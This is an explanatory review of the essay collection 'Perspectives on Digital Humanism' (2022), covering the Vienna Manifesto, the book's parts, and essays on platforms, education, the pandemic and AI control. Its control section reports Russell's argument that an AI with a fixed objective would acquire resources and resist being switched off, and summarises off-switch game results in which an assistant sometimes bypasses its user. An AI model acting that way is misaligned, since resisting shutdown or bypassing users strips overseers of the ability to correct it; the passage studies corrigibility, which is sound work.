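# The essay collection Perspectives on Digital Humanism (2022)

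## How the book came about and how it is organised

*Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022) is a collection of 46 short essays by 60 authors on what computing does to people and societies, and on what people can do about it. Hannes Werthner, Erich Prem, Edward A. Lee and Carlo Ghezzi edited the book, and Springer published it with free access. Many of the authors are computer scientists, and the others include philosophers, economists, lawyers, diplomats and librarians.

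Digital humanism is the view that people should analyse digital technology and shape it to serve human values, needs and rights. The name is easy to confuse with the digital humanities, in which scholars study history and culture with digital tools. Searching a million scanned newspapers by computer is work in the digital humanities, while asking who gains from a search engine's ranking, and how engineers could build it differently, is closer to digital humanism. The view rests on the claim that technology results from human choices, which means people can choose differently. TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, in a version for lay readers, explains that people choose what a system should optimise, whose problems it should solve and which business model it should follow, and that those choices then become part of the code, mostly out of sight.

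### From a book title to a manifesto

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld introduced the term "digital humanism" to German-speaking readers in 2018 with *Digitaler Humanismus*, an ethics for the age of artificial intelligence. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW) co-hosted a presentation that November and advertised the book in BBAW's *Digitaler Humanismus* as a bridge between philosophy and science fiction. An English translation, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's *Digital Humanism* (2022), came out only after *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*.

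In 2018, Vienna's city government was looking for its own guiding idea and commissioned a study to prepare a digital strategy in keeping with the city's humanistic tradition, according to *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020). Two of the study's four authors, Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig, worked for the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), a research funder, and later co-wrote the manifesto.

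TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, held the first workshop on digital humanism on 4 and 5 April 2019. According to TU Wien's *Summary*, more than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society came to hear 12 invited speakers. TU Wien's *Program* (2019) lists Allison Stanger and Hans Akkermans among the first morning's speakers, with Lee as moderator, and all three later wrote for the book. In the closing session, participants discussed a proposal for a manifesto, which they finished together online over the following weeks.

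The Vienna Manifesto is dated May 2019 and names 32 authors, led by Werthner according to the 2026 German reprint of the *Wiener Manifest*. More than 1,000 people have since signed it, according to the University of Vienna's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*. It opens by quoting Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web, that "the system is failing", and then discusses monopolies, filter bubbles, extremism on social media and surveillance. Eleven core principles follow. Designers should make technology that promotes democracy and inclusion. Companies must change social media and platforms to better protect privacy and free speech. Legislators should set rules, after broad public debate, that secure accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. Regulators should intervene against technology monopolies. Humans must make and answer for any decision that may affect human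 rights, and automated systems may only assist.

The other six principles concern researchers, teachers and practitioners. Disciplines should work together, universities should recognise a special responsibility, and researchers should engage openly with the public. Practitioners should accept that no technology is neutral. Future engineers need some humanities and social science, and schools should teach informatics (the usual European name for computer science) and its effects on society from early on. So in more than half of the principles, academics and engineers are asking something of themselves. The principles for legislators are firmly worded but give little guidance on how to apply them. For example, accuracy and equal treatment can conflict, and the manifesto has no rule for choosing between them.

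Its central idea also contains a tension. Werthner and his co-authors want people to shape technology "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans", yet a few paragraphs earlier they describe a co-evolution in which each changes the other. Lee takes up this issue in the book's first essay, where he denies that people ever had control. The tension remains in *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025), a conference statement that calls for co-evolution but firmly rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and society has to follow.

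When the pandemic ruled out in-person meetings, the initiative moved online. On 14 May 2020 it held a four-hour workshop on informatics in times of COVID-19. TU Wien's *Digital Humanism* (2020) lists the engineers' association IEEE among the co-organisers. A monthly lecture series began on 9 June, as Vitt (2020) announced in *Online Lecture Series on Digital Humanism*. Each session consisted of a half-hour talk and a half-hour discussion. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, gave the first lecture, *Lessons for Digital Humanism from Covid-19* (2020), and returned to the subject in his essay for the book.

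### How the editors made the volume

Werthner is a computer scientist at TU Wien. Prem runs eutema, a consultancy on research and innovation policy, and researches AI and the theory of knowledge. Lee, of the University of California, Berkeley, has worked for four decades on embedded software, the programs inside cars and other machines. He published *The Coevolution* in 2020. Ghezzi is an emeritus professor at the Politecnico di Milano who spent his career on software engineering and programming languages.

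The four editors invited colleagues to contribute and left the format to them, asking only for short pieces, which average about seven pages. Of the 60 contributors, 19 had helped write the manifesto and the rest came from outside that group. The editors mention a peer review phase but do not describe how it worked, though one contributor, Michael Caspersen, thanks anonymous reviewers for comments on an earlier version of his chapter.

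Funding came from the City of Vienna, the WWTF, the Austrian foreign ministry, a research centre at Berkeley and a research group at TU Wien. The WWTF had opened its first major call for digital humanism projects in 2020, according to its *Digital Humanism*. Some contributors had close ties to the funders: Stampfer directs the WWTF, Anita Eichinger is at the Vienna City Library, and Clara Blume and Martin Rauchbauer represented Austria in Silicon Valley. These ties are public and help explain why a book about computing also covers cities and diplomacy.

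TU Wien Informatics announced *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* on 22 September 2021. Springer released the electronic edition on 23 November and the hardcover a day later, with 2022 as the copyright year. Readers can also get the essays for free from TU Wien's site for the book. Springer counts 47 chapters because it includes a correction to chapter 19, Cansu Canca's essay on search engine rankings.

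In their preface, Werthner and colleagues trace humanism to two periods. Renaissance scholars, from the mid-fifteenth century to the end of the sixteenth, rediscovered antiquity and put people instead of the divine at the centre of art and ethics. Enlightenment thinkers of the late eighteenth century tied the word to freedom, democracy, education and human dignity. From both periods the editors take above all a concern for human rights, which they apply to digital settings. They know that critics connect the older ideal with a belief in European supremacy, and they deny any such mission. They also admit that digital humanism has several competing definitions and is still "in the process of theory building", with the book as one step. They collected views from which a theory might grow, and they let the contributors disagree even about the basic term.

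### The eleven parts

| Part | Essays | Question |
|---|---|---|
| I. Artificial Intelligence, Humans, and Control | 4 | Are people losing control over decisions to machines? |
| II. Participation and Democracy | 5 | How do digital technology and democratic practice affect each other, and who has no say? |
| III. Ethics and Philosophy of Technology | 4 | How does technology change ethics and knowledge, and what should ethics contribute to design? |
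| IV. Information Technology and the Arts | 4 | What does technology do to creativity, and what can culture offer technology? |
| V. Data, Algorithm, and Fairness | 3 | When do data and algorithms worsen the unfair treatment of groups, and when do they relieve it? |
| VI. Platform Power | 4 | What economic and social role do the giant platforms play? |
| VII. Education and Skills of the Future | 3 | What should the young learn, and how? |
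| VIII. Digital Geopolitics and Sovereignty | 5 | What becomes of sovereignty when technology is global and government national? |
| IX. Systems and Society | 5 | How should work, design and politics respond to digital change? |
| X. Learning from Crisis | 5 | What did the pandemic teach for the next crisis? |
| XI. Realizing Digital Humanism | 4 | What should researchers and politicians do next? |

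The editors acknowledge that no grouping is perfect, and some essays would fit in more than one group. For example, Cristiano Codagnone's essay on the platform economy after COVID-19 appears under platform power but could also have gone under lessons from the crisis.

### The arts

Weidenfeld warns in her essay against taking science fiction literally. She writes that a film about household robots kept as slaves is about humans and the people they look down on, and that viewers misread it when they take it as a preview of life with robots. She finds two stock types in recent films, the innocent robot and the demonic one, and traces both to a much older habit she calls primitivist, in which Western societies construct an Other and project onto it what they love or hate in themselves. American Indians long filled that role in the stories of settlers and their descendants, aliens took it over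 in the 1980s, and robots have it now. In her view, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were repeating the cliché of the evil Other when they warned of dangerous robots. Utopian hopes are old too, and she quotes Henry Ford, who in 1919 expected a new heaven and a new earth from his new technology. She objects that such visions take energy away from concrete ethical problems.

However, the origin of an image does not determine whether a danger is real. In the book's first part, Stuart Russell bases his worry about control on the way engineers specify objectives, without invoking evil robots. Weidenfeld's essay contains no answer to that kind of argument.

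Blume and Rauchbauer are friendlier to Silicon Valley. They want governments to send diplomats to technology companies, as Denmark did first and Austria did in 2020, and they want the companies to open their laboratories to artists and philosophers while products are still in development. For them, digital humanism combines a new humanism with the excitement of the transhumanists, who hope to cure old age and death by technology. Weidenfeld, whose essay is next to theirs in the same part of the book, counts the digital promise of eternal life among the fantasies to get rid of, so the two essays start from quite different ideas of what the term covers. Blume and Rauchbauer also expect that countries with very different political systems could support digital humanism without compromising on human rights. They give no example of this, and they describe how authoritarian governments use the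 word "sovereignty" to deflect criticism of their human rights record.

The other two essays on the arts are closer to everyday practice. Eichinger and Katharina Prager present libraries and archives as a model for handling masses of data, and Oliviero Stock argues for interfaces at cultural sites that adapt to each visitor.

### Education

Caspersen, of Aarhus University, starts with the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who called in 1967 for informatics to stand beside languages and mathematics in general education, so that computers would not be left to a few experts. Informatics became a permanent but optional general subject in Danish upper secondary schools in 2016. Caspersen co-chaired the group that wrote a curriculum for younger pupils in 2018, and about 5% of primary and lower secondary schools took part in a trial that was to run until 2021.

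He writes that most informatics courses give priority to technical content. The Danish curriculum gives equal weight to the interaction between the computer and the world. Pupils frame a real-world problem, turn it into a model that a computer can handle, build the program, and then examine how it affects its users. Each step has its own area of competence, and the last, "digital empowerment", is unusual. Pupils analyse the intentions and values in a digital product as they would those in a novel, but they may also redesign the product.

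The reason for this effort is that most of the world is blurred and uncertain, while the models that programmers build are strict and definite. People who see the world through such models may come to think of it in the models' terms. Caspersen describes a design but reports no results from the trial schools, and whether twelve-year-olds can learn this sort of criticism in a classroom remains an open question.

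Johanna Seibt, writing about social robots, is more cautious about curricula than the manifesto. She wants the humanities and social sciences in every development team from the beginning, but advises against new degree programmes for now. She argues that social reality is too intricate for graduates with piecemeal knowledge of several fields. She thinks teams need people fully trained in one discipline who have also taken about a semester of courses in working with the others. Enrico Nardelli argues for teaching the science of computing itself. Computers transform signs without grasping their meaning, and in his view education for digital humanism has to start from understanding this.

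### Lessons from the pandemic

Vardi asks why the world was unready for COVID-19 after 20 years of warnings. He answers that societies had pursued efficiency, the best fit to current conditions, and neglected resilience, the ability to cope when conditions change. He finds the same trade-off in biology. On a computer, simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution through many small changes, generally does better than algorithms that imitate sexual reproduction. Yet almost all animals reproduce sexually. Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou's 2016 explanation is that sex favours genes that work well in many combinations, which makes a species more adaptable when its environment shifts.

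Vardi then turns to the belief that self-interest in free markets serves society as a whole. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a way to measure the damage that selfish behaviour can do. Their measure, the "price of anarchy", is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no participant can gain by changing course alone) divided by the cost of the best outcome for everyone together. This ratio can be arbitrarily high in complex systems. Later work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou gave evidence that some systems take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. Vardi infers that prices and demand will have changed before they reach it.

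These results count against the idea that selfish choices add up to the common good. They support the claim about resilience less well, because a market could reach the social optimum for today's conditions and still collapse when conditions change. Vardi's better evidence is the Internet. Its designers built in redundancy and distributed control, which look wasteful, and it held up in March 2020 when work and teaching moved into people's homes. His remedy involves some compulsion, as with car insurance, which many drivers would not buy if the law didn't require it.

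Walter Hötzendorfer, a data protection researcher in Vienna, describes a contact tracing app that experts approved and the public distrusted. Such an app has to warn people that someone they met is infected, without revealing to anyone who met whom. In the design that most countries adopted, phones register each other by Bluetooth and each phone keeps its own anonymous record of contacts. The rival design sent records of infected users' contacts to a central server, where a malicious operator or an intruder might have worked out who knows whom. Hötzendorfer points out that the first design was better for effective warning, privacy and ease of programming, which rarely all favour the same design. Two essays later, Alfonso Fuggetta calls for a new balance between privacy and the public good, but this design, at least in theory, did not require trading one for the other.

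Google and Apple built a very similar scheme into their operating systems. Hötzendorfer doubts that their motives were noble, and he sees a problem in the fact that no country could practically do without the two companies. In Austria, two campaign groups and a security research centre inspected the national app, and its developers adopted their recommendations immediately. Many people still refused to use it because of what he calls a gut feeling. The reason to trust the app was the techniques that protect privacy, above all encryption, but these are hard to explain, and few people could follow the argument.

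He bases this diagnosis mainly on his own impression of Austria and Germany and on the European Data Protection Supervisor, who named lack of trust in confidentiality as the biggest obstacle. He offers no survey, and he allows that people may also have been put off by doubts about Bluetooth and by an app that never visibly did anything. In the book's last essay, Julia Neidhardt, Werthner and Stefan Woltran note that some people with reservations about contact tracing were posting their vaccination appointments on Facebook, which makes privacy look like an even less complete explanation.

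Niki Popper, whose group at TU Wien modelled the epidemic for the Austrian government, writes about a different misunderstanding between experts and their public. After a talk on influenza vaccination some years earlier, a medical professional asked him how many flu patients to expect on 17 March of the following year. Popper could not say, and thought the number would be useless anyway, but his model could compare strategies and show which one would keep infections lowest.

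## Can people control AI and the course of technology?

The manifesto calls on people to shape technology, but the book's contributors disagree about whether this is possible. Lee thinks nobody has ever controlled the course of technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also works at Berkeley, thinks engineers can keep machines under human control if they stop giving machines fixed objectives. Nida-Rümelin thinks people remain responsible because machines only simulate thinking.

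### Engineers as agents of mutation

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee uses "digital creationism" to mean the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision. He held this belief for most of his career, but now compares it to taking personal credit for a bag of groceries when other people developed the car, the farming and the economy that put the food in the bag. A programmer works with existing languages, libraries, search engines and message boards, and Lee believes that these affect the result more than all the programmer's deliberate decisions do. Whether the product succeeds depends at least as much on the surrounding culture as on its design.

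Lee takes his main example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy each boat from an earlier one, with variations. A very bad boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and in the end it is "the sea herself who fashions the boats". In the same way, Lee suggests, teenagers may have done more than software engineers to make Facebook what it is. Unlike the boats, Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook. Because of this coevolution, he compares steering technology to driving while the map keeps changing.

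Lee argues that privacy laws have produced small print and annoying pop-ups but little privacy, because legislators tried to change companies and engineers while users went on giving their data away. Ethics courses for engineers would not be enough either, he thinks, because the technologies that succeed are the ones that spread best, and bad outcomes could emerge even if every engineer behaved well. He expects bans on particular technologies to fail and warns that breaking up monopolies could speed up the mutations. He also doubts that keeping a human in charge of a decision helps if software is already influencing that human. His example is the phone game Pokémon GO, whose maker takes money from businesses to place a creature nearby and draw players to them.

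Lee writes that "we never had control", but he thinks people can still nudge the course of technology, much as gentle nudging can turn a supertanker. In a feedback loop, intervention at any point can change the outcome, so lawmakers could educate the public and regulate how people use technology as well as how companies design and sell it.

Alain's boat analogy makes Lee's argument look more fatalistic than it needs to be. Nobody made the sea, but legislators partly make the market in which software competes, and a heavy fine for misusing data changes which products survive. Lee counts penalties as nudges, so his objection is to how legislators wrote the privacy laws. He also gives no measurements to support his boldest claims, that tools matter more than decisions and that privacy laws have done little. Some bans have worked, such as the one under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, through which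 governments got manufacturers to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Lee rewrote the essay in 2024 as a textbook chapter and now asked whether people are in control at all. His new answer, "not really", was slightly milder. He took ChatGPT, which had appeared in the meantime, as new evidence, since even experts in machine learning had not expected language models to write so well. He also expanded a remark about pulling the plug. Finance, transport and the supply of goods increasingly run on systems that include AI, and he suspects that shutting them all down suddenly would go badly. The experts' surprise is weaker evidence than this dependence, because a drug company can be astonished by a new compound and still decide whether to sell it. Dependence is a more serious problem because people may be able to turn the systems off but not without doing serious harm.

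### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell traces the problem to how AI is designed. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. This works for chess, where winning is all that counts. In the real world, people can rarely specify everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue its stated objective even when this harms other things they value. It will also have reason to acquire resources and resist interference, since it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off.

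Russell's example is software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what users like, but also by making them more predictable. Russell writes that the algorithms will learn to make users more predictable and may be adding to political extremism. His only reference for this claim is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the claim is better read as a plausible mechanism than as a finding.

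He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty matters because the machine can reduce it. If it could never learn more, it could act on the average of the possible objectives, as in the standard model. When it can learn, it benefits from asking before it acts and from accepting correction.

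An assistance game is a mathematical model of this. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The human knows how the payoff depends on both their actions, while the machine only assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The human may therefore choose some actions partly to teach the machine.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Suppose the action is worth +50 to the human with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is correct.

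| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +50 | −50 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +50 | 0 | 30 |

Deferring is best because the human stops only the bad action. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 50 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 50 × *e*, or 30 − 50*e*. This is more than 10 only when *e* is below 0.4.

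The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the robot's plan is bad. In this example, the robot defers only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If it becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, it defers only if the human's error rate is under 5%. So the more certain a machine is about what its user wants, the weaker its reason to defer. Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that keeps asking is of little use.

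The result depends on several assumptions. The human must have preferences that a utility function can describe, and must act on them at least roughly. The robot must be maximising that same function, and must assign some probability to being wrong. Asking must have no drawback, the game must last only one round, and the human must know everything relevant that the robot knows.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), again co-written with Russell, dropped the last of these. In its example, an AI system helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether its code is old, which works on 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on 1.0 is worth 3, and running modern code on 2.0 is worth 5. Old code on 2.0 fails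 harmlessly and is worth −1, while modern code on 1.0 crashes the computer and is worth −5.

If the AI always asks, the user's best strategy is to agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, then, a perfectly loyal AI bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. If the AI could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication, or giving the user more information, can make the AI defer less. This matters because people worry most about machines that have information their users lack.

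Some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of separate utilities that guarantees deference in a version of this game.

### Assistance games since 2025

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, moved to the building game Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses a player wants to build. A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's early moves were wrong and earned a penalty, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team's algorithm predicts the player's goal and next moves, then uses these predictions to plan.

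With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the player around 65 of 245 actions. An assistant that imitated a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. The first assistant also responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. However, these players had a blueprint and a fixed goal, which people seldom have in life. Laidlaw and colleagues only outlined how the method might work for chatbots.

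A machine that is uncertain about what a human wants will not necessarily accept correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps build one of two block shapes. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. That is the only sensible move for the first shape, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the second. A robot that assumes the human is only building, not trying to inform it, treats the move as two-to-one evidence for the first shape. If it began with a probability of 0.3 for that shape, it ends at about 0.46 and completes the wrong one. The human's other move doesn't help either, so the human cannot stop this robot if it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. A robot that assumes the human picks moves in order to inform it infers the right shape at once. Lazarski and Fernández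 Fisac prove that this works for a certain class of games. Outside that class, exact solutions usually take too much computation.

Russell himself names two large open problems. One is how a machine should weigh the interests of many people, some of whom may be malicious or mainly want to have more than their neighbours. The other is that people's preferences change, and a machine might change them to make them easier to satisfy.

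Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, address the second problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They found the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant together earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee holds when preferences change from round to round, but only if their course was settled before the game began. The researchers also prove that learning how to help has fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

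Lee describes preferences that react to earlier rounds when he writes that Facebook changes its users, so the proofs are strongest where coevolution is absent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that testing whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people or shapes what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in preferences, such as those that come from thinking a case through, from changes an AI should perhaps ignore. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that being unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that the person has one.

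### What machines can do and what they are

Nida-Rümelin approaches control through responsibility. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, he rejects the theses of both strong and weak AI. Strong AI, as he uses the term, is the claim that there is no categorical difference between human thinking and what computers do. Weak AI is the claim that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding.

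Nida-Rümelin uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to argue against strong AI. An English speaker sits in a locked room with Chinese texts and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. The answers look like those of a native speaker, yet the person understands no Chinese. Nida-Rümelin points out that a real speaker refers to things, has aims and forms expectations, and the room does none of this. He adds Searle's later argument that a computer is physically only a series of electrical states, which count as symbols only because people interpret them. More generally, he thinks behaviour does not define a mental state, since a patient who keeps still at the dentist's may be in great pain.

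A defender of strong AI can reply that physics also describes neurons without mentioning meaning, yet we don't conclude from this that brains don't think. Nida-Rümelin needs to explain why a physical description is complete for computers but incomplete for people. He asserts this difference in the essay, which he calls programmatic, but does not establish it.

He uses logic to argue against weak AI. He writes that no algorithm can do the work of writing proofs, even in first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". He traces this to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. He reads the theorem as showing that the human mind does not work like an algorithm.

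That is more than the mathematics supports. A computer can list the proofs of first-order logic one by one and will eventually reach any proof that exists. No algorithm can recognise every case in which there is no proof, and nobody has shown that people can either. To see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way to tell.

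A mathematical result has since tested the claim about what machines can do. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, open for 47 years, is an algebraic relative of the question whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. The proofs concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table that differ only in plus and minus signs. One is easy to compute, but the other, over ordinary numbers, is not. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages, no human author and 73,000 lines of code that a computer used to check every step.

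新智元 also recalls Gödel's 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in roughly *n* or *n*² steps, it could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. So Gödel did not think his theorem ruled this out.

The new proofs do not establish weak AI, which is a claim about all human thinking, but they remove the reason to expect Gödel's theorem to keep machines out of research mathematics. They weaken Nida-Rümelin's second argument more. He argues that genuine innovation would be impossible if people were as deterministic as computers, because others could then foresee every new idea. But a fixed procedure can have results that nobody can foresee without running it, and software has now found a proof that was not part of existing knowledge.

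None of this weakens his case against strong AI, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin warns against two opposite mistakes about generative AI. People may treat ChatGPT as if it understood and acted, or see themselves as machines and give up the idea of personal responsibility. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on the argument from Gödel, because a bank is responsible for the loans it refuses even if its software judges applicants better than any clerk.

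### Dignity, experiments and the limits of principles

In *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, the Italian computer scientist Paola Inverardi ties dignity to the control a person has in daily life over information about herself and over the decisions that machines make on her behalf. Even a fair system can take away that control. For example, software that serves a queue strictly in order of arrival may prevent someone from giving up her place to an older woman. Inverardi borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which shapes the law, and soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond it. In her view, producers should guarantee that systems follow hard ethics, and users should be able to add their own soft ethics.

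In her main example, two rented self-driving cars are heading for the same parking space. The nearer car would normally take it, but it gives way because its passenger's settings favour generosity towards the sick and the other passenger has chosen to reveal that she is in poor health. The drawback is that a sick person has to disclose medical information to receive a courtesy. Lee's objection applies here too, since a person's settings protect her autonomy only if the machines around her have not already shaped her preferences.

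In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, Viola Schiaffonati of the Politecnico di Milano argues that engineers often run a kind of experiment that natural scientists do not. Without laboratory controls, they test an artefact, often of their own design, instead of a theory. Unlike an electron, an artefact such as a robot that looks after an elderly person at home can be good or bad at its job. Because nobody has much experience with such machines, their consequences are uncertain, and she wants developers to introduce them gradually, monitor their effects on society and revise the design. This is a practical answer to Lee, since people would deliberately do some of the selecting. The approach is harder to apply to software that reaches millions of users in days, and Schiaffonati leaves open how to put it into practice.

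Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, thinks appeals to ethical principles are important but insufficient without widely shared attitudes and practices to support them, because digital technology aggravates existing inequalities and conflicts of interest, and complex systems do not respond in proportion to what people do to them. She worries especially about prediction. Once people believe that an algorithm can predict the future, they act on its forecasts, which helps make them come true, and begin to see human judgement as unnecessary. She says little about which practices would prevent this.

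### Can good design settle outcomes?

Lee and Russell disagree less than their answers suggest. Russell knows that a good design will not spread by itself. He wants technical standards and expects companies to support them, because one bad failure could damage a whole industry. He also concedes that enforcement is a problem, given how badly the world has done against malicious software. Lee accepts that engineers supply the variations, and a machine that defers to its users would be an important variation.

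They disagree about what happens next. Suppose one company sells an assistant that asks questions and sometimes advises against what the user wants, while another sells one that flatters. If users prefer the flattering one, its design will spread, and the theorems about the first assistant, though still true, will make little difference. Everything researchers have proved or measured about assistance games so far concerns a machine that people have already chosen, usually with a single user and no competitor. This work supports Russell's claim that design changes a machine's incentives, but does not show that design determines what happens to a society.

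Researchers could get better evidence by assigning similar groups of people to assistants with different designs for a year or more, and measuring what each group wants before and after. If the harms varied with the design, that would favour Russell, but if much the same harms appeared under every design, Lee's account would look stronger. Researchers could also let people switch assistants and see whether the deferential one keeps its users. A third test would compare countries that require deferential designs with countries that don't, provided that researchers also record how often companies and users get round the rule.

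## Who should govern platforms, data and work?

Most of the book's essays on the digital economy begin by complaining that a few companies have too much power over what people see, buy and earn. Some authors blame weak government, some blame the technical structure of the web, and others blame the exclusion of the people most affected from the design of the systems. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, a new competition law will not help much if the fault lies in the web's technical structure.

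### Capitalism or bad governance?

The best-known diagnosis comes from outside the book, from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard. She uses "surveillance capitalism" for an economy in which companies collect personal data and profit by predicting and influencing behaviour. In a January 2021 newspaper essay, she went further and accused the large technology companies of an "epistemic coup". In her account, they took people's data, learned far more about people than people could learn about them, and manipulated the public until it could no longer agree on facts. The last stage of the coup, she argued, would be government by private computers.

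Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, accepts the harm but not the explanation. She objects to the word "coup" because coups are deliberate, and she thinks the companies gained political power by accident while short-sightedly pursuing shareholder value. She also argues that they do not act in league with governments, since Twitter and Facebook banned an American president and the European Union has legislated against their practices. Her main argument is that the Chinese state wants data just as much, although the Communist Party intervenes in business in ways she considers incompatible with capitalism. She concludes that capitalism is not the cause of surveillance and that the real problem is a lack of good governance.

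China's example shows that surveillance can arise without free markets, but the profit motive may still drive it in California, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though non-smokers get it too. Stanger's own remark about shareholder value is close to Zuboff's view. Their real disagreement is about whether law can separate profit from surveillance, and Stanger thinks it can. She wants people to own their personal data and have a right to be forgotten, and she wants governments to regulate the trade in such data and make algorithmic judgements more transparent.

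Stanger takes the idea of "private government" from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. It means arbitrary power that is not accountable to the people under it. China's leaders recognise no part of life in which the Party's interference would be improper. Democracies do recognise such limits, so she thinks they cannot copy China's uses of AI without giving up basic rights.

Stanger also writes that people could simply move to another platform, but Geoffrey Parker, who studies platforms at Dartmouth College, gives reasons to doubt this. He calls a platform an "inverted firm" because people outside it create most of the value. Airbnb, for example, competes with Marriott without owning any hotels. Every new host makes the site more useful to guests, and every new guest makes it more attractive to hosts, which economists call a network effect. Platforms also collect benefits that are too small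 for anyone to trade, such as the help that one viewer's film rating gives the next viewer. Anyone who leaves loses these benefits, and a competitor has to attract both providers and customers at once. Codagnone, a social scientist at the University of Milan, cites European surveys from the pandemic in which businesses relied more on platforms while earning less through them, with little sign that they switched.

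### App stores and precaution

James Larus, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, writes about Apple's and Google's control over phones. Apple let iPhone users install apps only from its own store, while Google allowed other stores but strongly favoured its own. Both took a 30% commission. When Apple made the email service ProtonMail sell accounts inside its app, ProtonMail raised its price by 30%.

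The companies justify their control as protection against malicious software. According to court documents that Larus cites, Apple's reviewers in 2016 spent 13 minutes on a new app and 6 on an update. One Apple engineer compared the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". Larus would let several organisations vet apps, as independent laboratories certify electrical goods, and let device owners decide how much risk to take.

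In its own court filing, however, Apple attributed 0.85% of malware infections to iPhones and 47.15% to Android phones, though these are shares of all infections, not rates per phone. But if the reviews were as hasty as Larus says, much of the difference may be due to the iPhone's sandbox, which isolates each app from the rest of the phone and can do the same for apps from other stores.

Codagnone compares two ways to decide how much proof of harm regulators need before they act. Under cost-benefit analysis, they weigh the expected effects of each rule. Under the precautionary principle, they act before anyone has proved harm, if the possible harm is serious and very uncertain, as governments did when they ordered lockdowns. The legal scholar Julie Cohen wants precaution for platforms. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, objects that strict rules can also have terrible consequences, so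 the principle can be used to argue against regulation. Codagnone sees merit in this objection, because broad rules could hurt small innovators and leave the giant platforms untouched, but he wants new competition powers against them.

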